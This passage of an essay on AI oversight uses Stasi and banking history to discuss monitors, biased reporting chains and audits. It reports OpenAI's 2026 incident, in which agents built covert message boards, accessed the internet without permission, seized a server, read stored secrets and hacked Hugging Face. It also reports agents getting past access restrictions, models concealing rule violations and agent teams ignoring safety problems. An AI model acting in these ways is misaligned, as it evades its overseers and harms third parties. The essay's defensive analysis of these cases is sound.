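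The test also included too few safe runs to show whether a cascade could reach a false-positive rate of 0.009%. There were 68, and by the rule of three, even a monitor that flagged none of them could have a true rate as high as 4.4%. Showing a rate below 0.009% would take about 33,000 safe runs without a false alarm. The 5.9% is uncertain too, because the tuned cascade wrongly flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in a separate set. Zhang and colleagues also left out runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe without completing it, and runs on which the benchmark's two judges disagreed. Real logs will contain both kinds of run, which are probably harder to judge.

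Fourteen of the 59 detections came only from refusals. The auditor was an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's safety filters sometimes rejected a request because the log contained harmful material. The researchers counted each rejection as a detection. Without these 14, recall could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alert is the safe choice, since the most alarming logs might otherwise go unreviewed. But a developer should count refusals separately, because the auditor did not evaluate those logs.

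In two further simulations, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs, the cascade caught every attack without a false alarm and used over 80% fewer tokens than full auditing. Most of the saving came from the harmless runs, in which the gate almost never called the auditor. Harmless runs make up almost all ordinary traffic, so a cascade may save more computing in practice than it did in the simulations. However, ordinary traffic also includes legitimate sensitive work, which the simulations left out.

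### When every step looks harmless

Many safety controls judge one action at a time, blocking it if it is forbidden and asking the user about it if it is sensitive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this stopped being enough for an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Each step of a long task can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. In one case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve itself.

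Another case shows how much a judgement can depend on the start of the log. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, but the public benchmark's own instructions asked for results as a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access, then followed the benchmark's instructions. Opening a pull request is routine for a coding agent, so a monitor that saw only that step would have had no reason to object.

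OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory while the agent is working. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is bypassing an instruction or a safety limit, it can pause the session and alert the user. The March 2026 monitor read sessions only after they had ended, so a mistake in the first few minutes of a ten-hour session could have gone unreviewed for nearly ten hours.

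When a monitor can pause the work, a false alarm delays the agent as well as taking up a person's time. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. It says this did not weaken the safeguards, but it has not published a false-alarm rate. The user decides whether to continue after an alert, and users who see many false alarms may develop the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured in its testers.

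Long trajectories also produce more false alarms if the monitor scores each step separately. If every harmless step has a 0.01% chance of setting off an alert, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 10-step task and 4.9% for a 500-step task. False alarms can increase even faster with run length under a rule that counts suspicions. If an auditor wrongly calls 5% of harmless actions suspicious, each independently of the rest, a rule of three suspicions, like the one in the cascade experiment, would wrongly flag about 1% of runs with 10 audited actions and 88% of runs with 100. In the experiment itself, the rule added eight detections and one false alarm on the test set, but two detections and five false alarms on the other set.

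A monitor that reads the whole trajectory avoids this problem because it makes one judgement about all the steps. But it then has to connect an action to an instruction from hours earlier. OpenAI found that its working models got worse at remembering instructions as tasks grew longer, and a monitor built on a similar model may have the same weakness. The auditor in the cascade experiment avoided this because it received the original task with every action it judged.

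### Where to place a fixed number of checks

When agents work in teams, one agent can build on another's mistake. A developer that checks only the final result may find the mistake late and have to redo most of the work, but checking every agent in every round takes a lot of resources. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of checks in advance and calculates where they will help most.

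The method gives each output a weight equal to the number of rounds since its agent's last check times the number of outputs it could affect, including itself. If an agent was last checked three rounds ago and five later outputs depend on its work, the weight is 3 × 6 = 18. Without using suspicion scores, a program places the first check where it removes the most unchecked weight from the work that follows, then recalculates and repeats until the budget runs out.

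In the experiments, Wang and colleagues told one in five agents to feed the others false or misleading information. On 150 reasoning questions, this cut accuracy from 92% to 39%. Planned checks at 40% of the possible points brought it back to 86%, compared with 82% for the same number of random checks. When agents developed research ideas together, planned checks raised the score to 0.90, about what the team achieved without sabotage, while random checks reached 0.82.

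More checking gave smaller improvements and more false alarms. When no agent was misbehaving, checking 20% of the points produced no false alarms on the reasoning questions. Checking 40% produced false alarms on 4.7% of the questions, and checking every point raised that to 12%. These results measure how well the team did its task, so we can learn little from them about an agent that does its job well while doing something forbidden on the side. The rate of sabotage was also far higher than a developer should expect in ordinary use.

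### How the Stasi sorted its suspects

The Stasi couldn't investigate all 16 million East Germans closely, so it sorted them in stages. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online document collection, officers used general security vetting for groups of people with special powers. If someone looked suspicious, officers could open a person check (*operative Personenkontrolle*, or OPK) or a full case (*Operativer Vorgang*, or OV).

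The Stasi introduced person checks in 1971. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, officers used them to test suspicions of crime, to look for "hostile-negative" attitudes, and to protect people in sensitive posts. A full case usually began with signs of something the Stasi regarded as a crime, and it extended to the suspect's family, friends and colleagues. It could end in a criminal investigation, an attempt to recruit the suspect, or a covert campaign to destroy the person's reputation and self-confidence. Officers could also drop the case if they failed to confirm the suspicion.

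Bernd Eisenfeld's study of the Stasi's own statistics, in a volume available from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, shows how much these stages reduced the number of people under scrutiny. Between 1985 and 1988 the Stasi worked on about 20,000 person checks and 4,500 to 5,000 full cases a year. It closed about 8,000 person checks a year, and 9% of those led to a full case. Eisenfeld estimates that about 19,000 people a year, or roughly 0.1% of the population, were under especially close surveillance or direct prosecution. In the army, the department responsible for nearly 300,000 soldiers and civilian employees had 22,585 informers in 1987, but the Stasi-Mediathek lists only 312 person checks and 59 full cases for 1988.

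The 9% is the share of checks that officers escalated. It doesn't measure how often they were right by any standard outside the Stasi, so it is not equivalent to a monitor's precision, although it is close to the 7.4% in the running example. Some checks were meant to protect people and were unlikely to become full cases. Officers also had reason to find material for full cases, because a 1976 directive instructed their superiors to use person checks for that purpose.

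The Stasi's idea of an enemy determined whom its officers looked for. Mielke (1976), in *Stasi-Richtlinien*, justified the system as protection against "hostile-negative forces". The Stasi joined the two words to stress that a merely negative person might become hostile. It also habitually saw critics as agents of foreign subversion. Eisenfeld attributes this to the ruling party's claim to share everyone's interests, which left little room for opposition from within. Under the 1976 directive, informers were to report on suspects' contacts with Westerners, behaviour at important political events, friends and strength of will. Almost anyone could look suspicious on some of these points. An AI developer that asks its monitor to find "concerning behaviour" without defining it will have the same problem.

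Officers also concentrated on people who were easy to identify. In the early 1980s, according to reports from 27 district offices, 32% of full cases and 27% of person checks concerned people who had applied to leave the country without meeting the official conditions. By applying, they had given the state their names. What the Stasi called ideological subversion and underground political activity accounted for only 13% of full cases and 6% of person checks. This priority was arguably reasonable, because the movement to leave was far larger than the opposition. The Stasi counted about 111,000 applicants in spring 1988, and only about 2,500 more or less active members of opposition groups the following year.

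### The feedback trap

Reviewers who read only the outputs a monitor flags never find out what it misses. Suppose that each month agents weaken tests 500 times and misreport experimental results 500 times, and the monitor flags 90% of the weakened tests but only 5% of the false reports. Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs will confirm 450 weakened tests and 25 false reports. They will conclude that false reports make up about 5% of the incidents, when they make up half.

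The developer then retrains the monitor on these 475 confirmed cases, nearly all of which are weakened tests. Recall rises to 95% for weakened tests and falls to 2% for false reports. The following month, reviewers confirm 475 weakened tests and only 10 false reports. The monitor appears to have improved, and false reporting appears to have fallen by more than half, although the agents' behavior has not changed. Reviewers would not discover the mistake by reading the alerts more carefully.

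The Stasi's rules encouraged the same loop. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the 1976 directive required officers to concentrate informers in "priority areas" and have them look there for signs of hostile acts. More informers in an area meant more reports from it, which could then justify its priority. Areas with few informers looked calm. Closing a person check could also be harder than opening one. Under a directive from the Ministry for State Security (MfS, 1981), officers had to drop a check once they had shown that the original signs were insignificant or no longer applied, but their superiors had to make sure that dropped checks could be taken up again if the political situation changed.

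There is some evidence of what the Stasi missed. Between 1985 and 1988, about half of its criminal investigations began without a direct lead from its own earlier work. More than two fifths of the investigations concerned attempts to leave the country illegally, and some of the people involved may have attracted no attention until they reached the border. Other cases stayed unsolved. In December 1980 somebody posted 1,275 letters in three cities, urging people to refuse to serve the system, and in the summer of 1982 the Stasi still did not know who had sent them.

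The Stasi did not fall into this trap completely, because its officers also watched the economy. At the Bitterfeld chemical works, they reported on leaking pipes, crumbling buildings and dangers to the workers. According to another essay in the Bundesarchiv volume, the Stasi succeeded in tracking individuals until the end of October 1989 but was overwhelmed by the failing economy. Its officers could see the economic trouble coming, but they could do little about worn-out machinery with informers and case files.

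If developers improve a monitor using only its confirmed alerts, it will get better mainly at finding what it already finds. The cascade that Zhang and colleagues tuned improved because the tuning model was given harmful runs that earlier versions had missed, which the benchmark's labels identified. Developers don't have such labels in live use. Even with the labels, recall reached 95% on the runs used for tuning but only 72.8% on new tasks.

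OpenAI's March 2026 monitor passed only suspicious-looking interactions to human reviewers. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI defended this as a way to limit how much its staff read of one another's sessions. That is a real benefit, but reviewers who read logs only after an alert cannot discover what the monitor misses. A developer can look for those misses and keep most of the benefit by setting aside a small, fixed share of reading time for random audits.

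A record of how each confirmed case was first found is also useful. If half of the cases came from complaints, accidents or audits, the monitor was first to find only half of the known cases, and probably a smaller share of all cases. The developer can also raise the priority of work that has gone unread for a long time, as Wang and colleagues do. Leaving this factor out of their calculation lowered the average score on one set of tasks from 0.82 to 0.76, a larger drop than leaving out an output's influence caused. If nobody has read the payroll agents' logs since the spring, some of those logs should go to the top of the list, even if their suspicion scores are low.

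## Keeping reports truthful on their way to those in charge

Finding misbehaviour achieves little unless someone with the power to act hears about it. The head of an AI company can't read 10 million trajectories a month, or even the 10,000 that her staff read. She reads a summary, usually based on other summaries, and the people who write them often have reasons to make the news sound better than it is.

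Suppose a finding passes from a reviewer to the head of the review team, then to the head of safety, then to the person who prepares the chief executive's briefing. If each of the four passes on 80% of the unwelcome content, about 41% (0.8⁴) reaches the chief executive. At 90% it would be 66%, and at 70% only 24%. This can happen without anyone lying, because each person shortens a long document for a busy reader and could defend every cut.

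Findings can also become vaguer as they are passed up. Suppose a reviewer writes that an agent switched off a test so that its faulty code would pass. The head of the team shortens this to "agent modified tests". The head of safety groups it with a dozen other cases under "test quality", and the chief executive reads that engineers are working to improve test quality. That summary technically covers the finding, but gives her no reason to ask about it.

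### The path of a Stasi report

A Stasi report often began at a meeting between an informer and a case officer. For *The Stasi legacy*, Miller (1997) interviewed ten former informers and read the files of eight of them. She describes case officers who acted as their informers' friends, mentors and even therapists. That closeness may have led informers to speak more freely, but it also gave them a reason to tell the officer what he hoped to hear.

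According to the Stasi Mediathek, evaluation groups at the Stasi's regional headquarters and central departments then rated and selected the incoming information and wrote reports for party and state officials. They took professional guidance from the Central Evaluation and Information Group (ZAIG in German), which worked directly under the minister and wrote the reports for the national leadership. An informer's observation therefore usually had to get past a case officer, an evaluation group, ZAIG and finally Mielke or one of his deputies.

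The party had asked for this system after the uprising of June 1953 took it by surprise and it wanted regular reports on the state of the country. According to the Stasi Mediathek, the small group that wrote them grew in 1955 and 1956 into a department with three specialist sections. The new department had plenty of unwelcome news to report in 1956, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes and Hungarians rose against their government. In 1957 it shrank sharply again because of a conflict between Walter Ulbricht, the party leader, and Ernst Wollweber, the minister in charge of the Stasi. The conflict was about more than reports, but any officer who watched it could see that a unit reporting on public discontent depended on the goodwill of the people it reported to.

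The Stasi also controlled what outsiders could learn about its work. According to an essay in a Bundesarchiv volume, Stasi investigators kept two files on each criminal case. The public prosecutor, who formally supervised the investigation, saw the main file, which held the legally presentable material. The second file held internal letters, material from the surveillance departments and reports from informers in the cells. Stasi rules strictly forbade showing it to the prosecutor, although it contained the most sensitive parts of the case. An AI company's board or an outside auditor would be in a similar position if it saw only documents the safety team had prepared for it.

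### Accurate reports that changed little

Many of the reports that reached the regime's leaders in 1989 were not reassuring, which suggests that distortion along the way was not the main problem. In *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, Münkel (2024) concludes from that year's reports that the Stasi knew very precisely what was happening. It had informers in all the opposition groups and tapped many of their leaders' telephones. Its analysts attributed discontent to the shortages, the travel restrictions, the party's control of the media and the reforms in Poland and the Soviet Union, the same causes historians have since settled on.

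ZAIG wrote 239 domestic reports in 1989. Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 of them before his colleagues removed him on 18 October. Egon Krenz, his successor, received 94 over the year. Honecker's handwritten notes show that he looked at his copies, but not how seriously he took them. After his fall he said that he had given the reports little attention because he could learn the same things from the Western media. Münkel finds that the reports went far beyond what Western media had published.

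She also compared the reports with the minutes of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the party. In 1989, its members referred directly to a ZAIG report at only one meeting, when they discussed the opposition's plans for the local elections in May. They made four such references in 1988 and one in 1976, about a motorcycle works that had polluted a river. These counts understate the Stasi's influence, because Mielke also briefed Honecker in private and the Politburo often discussed events that the reports had covered. But the counts provide little evidence that written warnings drove the Politburo's decisions.

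The reports also contained advice. On 30 October the Stasi recommended against suppressing New Forum, a large opposition group, because this would not calm the situation. On 6 November Krenz could read that the people had lost all trust in the previous leadership. A week later Mielke told parliament that the Stasi had reported every shortcoming. Münkel considers this largely true and doesn't attribute the leaders' failure to a lack of information from the Stasi.

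Even so, the Stasi withheld some news from the leadership. On 10 October ZAIG finished a long report on the mass demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg, including the protesters' expectation that the state would now begin the dialogue it had promised. The report was meant for several Politburo members, but Werner Irmler, the head of ZAIG, ordered that it stay inside the Stasi. The Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz mit Information* shows that on 16 October, the day before the Politburo moved against Honecker, Mielke sent Krenz a report on the worsening public mood to support Krenz's challenge. The leaders' access to the truth depended partly on which of them Mielke and his staff wanted to help.

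### A question that suggested its own answer

On 31 August 1989 Mielke met the heads of the Stasi's regional headquarters, who were closer to events than he was. Stasi Mediathek's *Dienstbesprechung zwischen Mielke und den Chefs der Bezirksverwaltungen* describes how he broke with custom by letting them speak first. This was sensible, because subordinates are unlikely to contradict an opinion they have just heard from their minister. But he often interrupted them, then spoke for as long as all of them combined.

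The meeting became famous because Mielke asked one officer whether "17 June" would break out tomorrow, meaning another uprising like the one in 1953. The officer said it would not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. The head of the Leipzig region admitted that the mood was bad but said the Stasi had a firm hold on power. Less than six weeks later, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces let them pass.

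Mielke heard about the bad mood, but it was much harder to say aloud that the regime might lose control, partly because the speaker would have seemed to be admitting that he had failed at his job. An executive who asks a safety team "We have this under control, don't we?" will probably get the same kind of answer. She would learn more by asking what could go wrong in the next month and which of those things the team would be unable to detect.

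The party's leaders had also made up their minds before the meeting. According to the Stasi Mediathek, they believed that summer that East Germany was stable while the reforming countries around it slid into turmoil.

### Facts without a category

In *Political Epistemics* (2010), the sociologist Andreas Glaeser argues that socialism failed partly because the party could not produce a useful understanding of the society it ruled, a deeper explanation than fear or flattery. He studied the Stasi officers who tried to control East Berlin's peace and civil rights groups in the 1980s. Officials often knew a lot about the problems in front of them, but the party was so sure of Marxism-Leninism that it treated local findings that questioned the theory as misguided or hostile. Officers had no accepted way to develop such findings or combine them into a different overall picture.

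In Glaeser's account, this is why officers misread the critics who wanted a more democratic socialism. The only official categories for such critics were enemies and people misled by enemies, and each new report that used these categories seemed to confirm that they were right.

The reports from 1989 support much of this. On 19 September ZAIG described the new opposition groups in detail, then stressed their leaders' links to Western politicians, journalists and "subversive" organisations. Münkel notes that such explanations became more common again that month, as the regime was losing control. At the peak of the demonstrations, the analysts reported the events, slogans and demands but did not discuss what the protests meant for the party's hold on power. After security forces beat back crowds in Dresden in early October, ZAIG praised the forces' discipline and readiness for sacrifice. On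 7 November, two days before the Berlin Wall opened, it delivered its usual quarterly statistics on border traffic.

The same collection contains evidence against the strongest version of Glaeser's argument. ZAIG wrote a separate series of reports on the public mood, mainly for Mielke, his deputies and heads of department. These usually contained the frankest analysis. Some analysts could evidently describe discontent without blaming the West, and they did so more readily for colleagues than for the party. In the last weeks before the Wall opened, the old stereotypes began to fade from the reports to the leadership as well. The official categories probably limited both what officers thought and what they dared to tell their superiors, and the written record isn't enough to separate the two cleanly.

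Review teams at AI companies use categories too. If reviewers have to file every case under "security", "deception" or "poor quality", they will put a new kind of misbehaviour in the closest category, and it won't be visible in the monthly totals. A "none of these" box, with a sentence of explanation, lets them record such cases separately. Someone senior should read those explanations in full, because a count of them conveys almost nothing.

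### Complaints as a second source

Communist leaders knew that officials slanted their reports. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who has worked in the archives of several communist states, describes how the leaders tried to get around this. They collected reports from the secret police, the party and the state news agencies, which wrote confidential bulletins. They also encouraged citizens to write letters of complaint about flats, shortages and rude officials, and had staff count and analyse the letters.

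Complaints had an advantage over informers' reports because people wrote them voluntarily, about things they wanted fixed. Dimitrov argues that complaints let leaders discover discontent while it was still about problems such as a leaking roof, before it turned into protest. This worked only as long as people expected an answer. In Bulgaria, complaints fell in the 1980s as citizens lost faith in the system. An official who looked only at the totals could have mistaken the decline for growing satisfaction.

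These letters did not save the regimes, and leaders with several sources could still ignore them all. But Dimitrov's evidence is a practical warning for AI companies. If employees file 40 reports about agents in one quarter and 15 in the next, the agents may have improved, or employees may have stopped reporting because nobody replied to the first 40. A company can tell which happened only if it records how many reports led to an answer or a change, and asks people who have stopped reporting why they stopped.

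### When targets produce the findings

Soviet leaders created the opposite distortion in 1937, when they decided in advance how many enemies their secret police should find. An order that July gave every region a quota of "anti-Soviet elements", totaling about 76,000 people to shoot and 193,000 to send to camps. Regional chiefs could ask Moscow for higher quotas, and many did, because asking showed zeal and a low total could look like sympathy for the enemy. Officers filled the quotas from old lists of suspects and obtained confessions by torture. By the time the operation ended in November 1938, its tribunals had sentenced about 767,000 people, nearly three times the original total, and had condemned about 387,000 of them to death.

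Reports reaching Moscow seemed to confirm that the country was full of enemies, but they contained no information about how many there really were, because the totals would have met the targets regardless. This was mass murder, and nothing in AI monitoring is morally comparable. But in both cases, a number stops being a meaningful measurement once the people who produce it have to reach a target.

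If a manager expects each reviewer to confirm 20 cases of misbehaviour a month, reviewers will confirm 20, partly by stretching the definition of misbehaviour. Reviewers may also class some serious incidents as moderate if the manager has promised the board fewer than five serious ones a quarter. It is safer to set targets for the work, such as reading a fixed number of random logs within a week, and not for the number of findings.

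### Fines that make reports worthless

Penalties for failing to report can also make reports less useful. Many countries require banks to tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering, and fine them if they don't. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows that if the fines are too high, banks protect themselves by also reporting transactions that are only slightly suspicious, so the authorities get less information even though they receive more reports.

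A simplified version shows how this happens. Let *c* be the cost of filing a report, *F* the fine for laundering that the bank did not report, and *q* the chance that a given transaction is laundering. If every unreported case eventually comes to light, staying silent costs the bank *qF* on average, so it files a report whenever

*q* > *c* / *F*.

Suppose a report costs $100. The bank has 100 transactions with a 50% chance of being money laundering, 900 with a 5% chance and 9,000 with a 0.5% chance. Investigators have time to examine 100 reports and can't tell which ones the bank found most suspicious.

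| Fine | Bank reports if the chance exceeds | Reports filed | Real cases among them | Real cases found in 100 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5 |
| $100,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 140 | 1.4 |

Under the highest fine, the bank reports nearly three times as many real cases as under the lowest, but investigators find fewer than two of them. The bank knew which 100 transactions were the most suspicious, but filing them with 9,900 others hid that information from investigators. The authorities could recover it by lowering the fine, charging a fee for each report, or getting the bank to rank its reports honestly. Ranking is the least reliable option, because a bank might also fear a fine for placing a genuine case near the bottom.

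The evidence on real banks is mixed. In an earlier version of the paper, Takáts (2006) found the data consistent with the model. In *Know your red flags*, Meinzer (2025) links a sharp increase in reports to record fines on large banks, among other causes, and describes authorities facing a growing volume of reports. But *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), which compares banks in Italy before and after official inspections, found that inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some action. The increase was not limited to poor reports. This doesn't refute the model, which concerns excessive fines. If banks are reporting too little, moderate pressure should improve the information the authorities receive.

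In the United States, banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. That is more than 12,000 a day. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 banks about their work in 2017. They had examined about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, and law enforcement agencies had contacted them about a median of 4% of those reports. This figure is a poor estimate of how many reports are useful, because the banks want lighter rules and so have an interest in a low figure, and because it excludes investigators who search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. But it does explain why bank staff might doubt that anyone reads their reports.

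If an AI company tells its staff or its monitors that missing a case is unforgivable but a false alarm does no harm, they will report every odd log to the safety team as a possible incident. A better rule is to require reporters to state briefly how likely and how harmful they think the problem is, and never to punish an estimate that was reasonable when they made it.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

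In AI development, the first report is often the agent's own final message, which the user may pass on without opening the log. Developers should treat this message as a claim by an interested party, even if the agent has no interests in the human sense, because training may have rewarded the agent for work that looked successful.

In December 2025 OpenAI described an experiment in training a model to report honestly on its own behaviour. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request and then wrote a "confession", listing the instructions it had received and whether it had followed them. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not lower the score for the original answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

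That 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that the model concealed is higher. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't recognised. Confessions are still easy to collect from every trajectory, and they are useful evidence when they admit something. Confessions that report no violations are much weaker evidence, and a developer should still check a random sample of them against the logs.

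The method is promising because it scores the confession separately from the answer. If confessing lowered the answer's score, training would teach the model either to misbehave less or to confess less, and confessing less might well be easier to learn.

### Agents that notice a problem and leave it

When agents work in a team, each may complete its own part properly while none reports a problem with the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this with five Anthropic models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents received 400 invented patient records and had two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

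No program could meet both goals. The test set contained 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if the program discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to miss, and the researchers compared a single agent's choices with those of a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

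Teams built from the three more capable models gave up much more safety than teams built from the two weaker models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points for the two weaker models. But teams of more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others ranged from 12 to 17.

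To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Agents in sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it would discharge patients with sepsis. When they discovered the problem, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored it, passed responsibility to another agent or argued that it was acceptable. When the researchers controlled for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the single agent's advantage over the team fell from 24 points to about 4, averaged across the models. In the recommender task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap, and did so consistently only for Opus 4.7.

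As one remedy, the researchers told every programmer to raise any safety concern with the manager, which would decide what to do. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task. A duty to report can't help with a problem that no agent has looked for, and it leaves the decision with a manager that, in this setup, could read the shared files but not change them. Having agents review one another's work was also unreliable, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

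The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to put one programmer in charge of overall safety, with authority to change any file. This brought sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. The safety lead seems to have worked by getting somebody to test the program and fix the problems they found. The document barely affected testing or fixing, but it probably made every agent more cautious in its own part.

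The experiment covered only one company's models, and it forced a conflict between goals that real projects might resolve by asking for more money. It also measured the safety of the finished product, so it is indirect evidence about honest reporting. But it suggests that an instruction to escalate concerns is a weak safeguard unless some agent has the job of looking for them.

### AI summaries of AI logs

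A company whose reviewers have run out of time will be tempted to have one model summarise the logs and another combine the summaries into a report. This adds the same kind of layers in which news got lost in the Stasi. If a subagent, a lead agent, a summarising model and a reporting model each pass on 80% of the unwelcome details they receive, about 41% reach the first human reader.

AI models can also drop such details, though not out of fear for their careers. A summary has to be short, and a single forbidden command takes up one line of a log that may run to thousands. The summarising model may also rely on the agent's own explanation, which is often the clearest text in the log. If both models come from the same developer, they may classify the same actions as normal.

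When Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read transcripts, they let it record a behaviour only if it quoted, word for word, the passage that proved it. A program can instantly check whether a quotation appears in the log, and a person can read the lines around it in a minute or two. The rule was especially important in their study because the model already had each run's outcome and might have assigned blame to fit it.

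Quotations protect against invented findings but not against omissions. To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the log. They could list the five most important events in a trajectory before opening the summary, then count how many the summary includes. Checking 50 trajectories a month at 12 minutes each takes about ten hours and gives the company an estimate of how much each layer omits. The Stasi's leaders had no such estimate, and few organisations have one for reports written by people.

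### Keeping a way around the summaries

A leader can guard against softened reports by reading a few raw cases every month. Suppose a program picks ten logs at random from the cases her staff dismissed as harmless, and she or an adviser outside the safety team reads them in two hours. If the staff had played down 30% of the dismissed cases, the chance of seeing at least one of those would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. At 10%, it would be 65%. Ten logs are too few to measure how often agents misbehave, but they are enough to expose staff who routinely play down problems. The program has to choose the cases because the staff would pick the ones that look best.

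She also needs a second channel that doesn't pass through the same people. If a chain of four layers delivers 41% of the bad news, two such chains would deliver about 65% (1 − 0.59²), but only if they lose news independently. Two teams that report to the same executive, use the same categories and depend on the same monitor will tend to omit the same cases. A better second channel might be an internal auditor who reports to the board, or a direct line for any engineer who thinks a warning has stalled, as one did during OpenAI's agent incidents in the summer of 2026.

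Both measures depend on people being willing to report bad news. Take an engineer who finds that an agent under her supervision has broken a rule. If reporting it costs her *R* hours of meetings and forms, and hiding it would cost *C* hours with probability *p* of discovery, she is better off reporting only if

*R* < *pC*.

With *R* at 10 hours, *C* at 100 and *p* at 5%, she loses 5 hours on average by staying silent and 10 by reporting. The company can make reporting the better choice for her by raising the penalty for silence above 200 hours or by cutting the loss from reporting below 5. Takáts's model is a good reason to start with the loss from reporting, because a heavy penalty for silence also pushes people to report things they don't believe are problems. A five-minute form that carries no blame mainly removes the reason to hide a real problem.

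The company will still have to discipline anyone who deliberately helped an agent break the rules. It should keep that decision separate from the report, much as OpenAI kept the score for a confession separate from the score for the answer. Engineers will judge the policy by what happens to the first person who uses it, so a manager who receives an unwelcome report should thank the engineer, tell her what will happen next and keep the report out of her performance review.

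## Acting on warnings and searching old logs: OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff saw several signs that agents in its research systems were exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. They did not shut the activity down until 19 July. By then some of the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

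OpenAI had kept detailed logs, which investigators later used to reconstruct the events, often to the minute. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Also on 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. Their investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the account of who noticed what, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

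### From the first message to the break-in

On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed. It left a note on an internal server that supplied agents with software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately. By 26 May some of them were also reaching the internet from environments where OpenAI had not allowed it. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the unauthorized internet access. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whom the team told.

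On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. They also found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The responders took it offline, saved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. But according to OpenAI, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response. Testing resumed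 on 7 July.

Within a day agents were back on the internet, and on 8 July they set up a new message board. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began when an agent found user credentials exposed on the internet on 10 July. Over the next three days agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

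Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, another security alert, about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, led responders to the agents. The responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

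Nearly eight weeks had passed since the internal team noticed the message board, and two weeks had passed between the June alert and the first access to Hugging Face's production servers. The July alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

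### What complete logs were worth

Using the logs, investigators dated the first file that an agent wrote to the package server to 20 April, before anyone had noticed the behaviour and about three weeks before the first message. The logs also helped them explain the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and many of those tasks were probably impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they kept looking for ways to cheat.

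OpenAI could have identified those 198 tasks before the test began. In their discussions, the agents mentioned each of these tasks about 47 times as often, on average, as each of the other 700. A developer that divides its trajectories into risk groups could put those from unsolved tasks in a separate group and read more of them.

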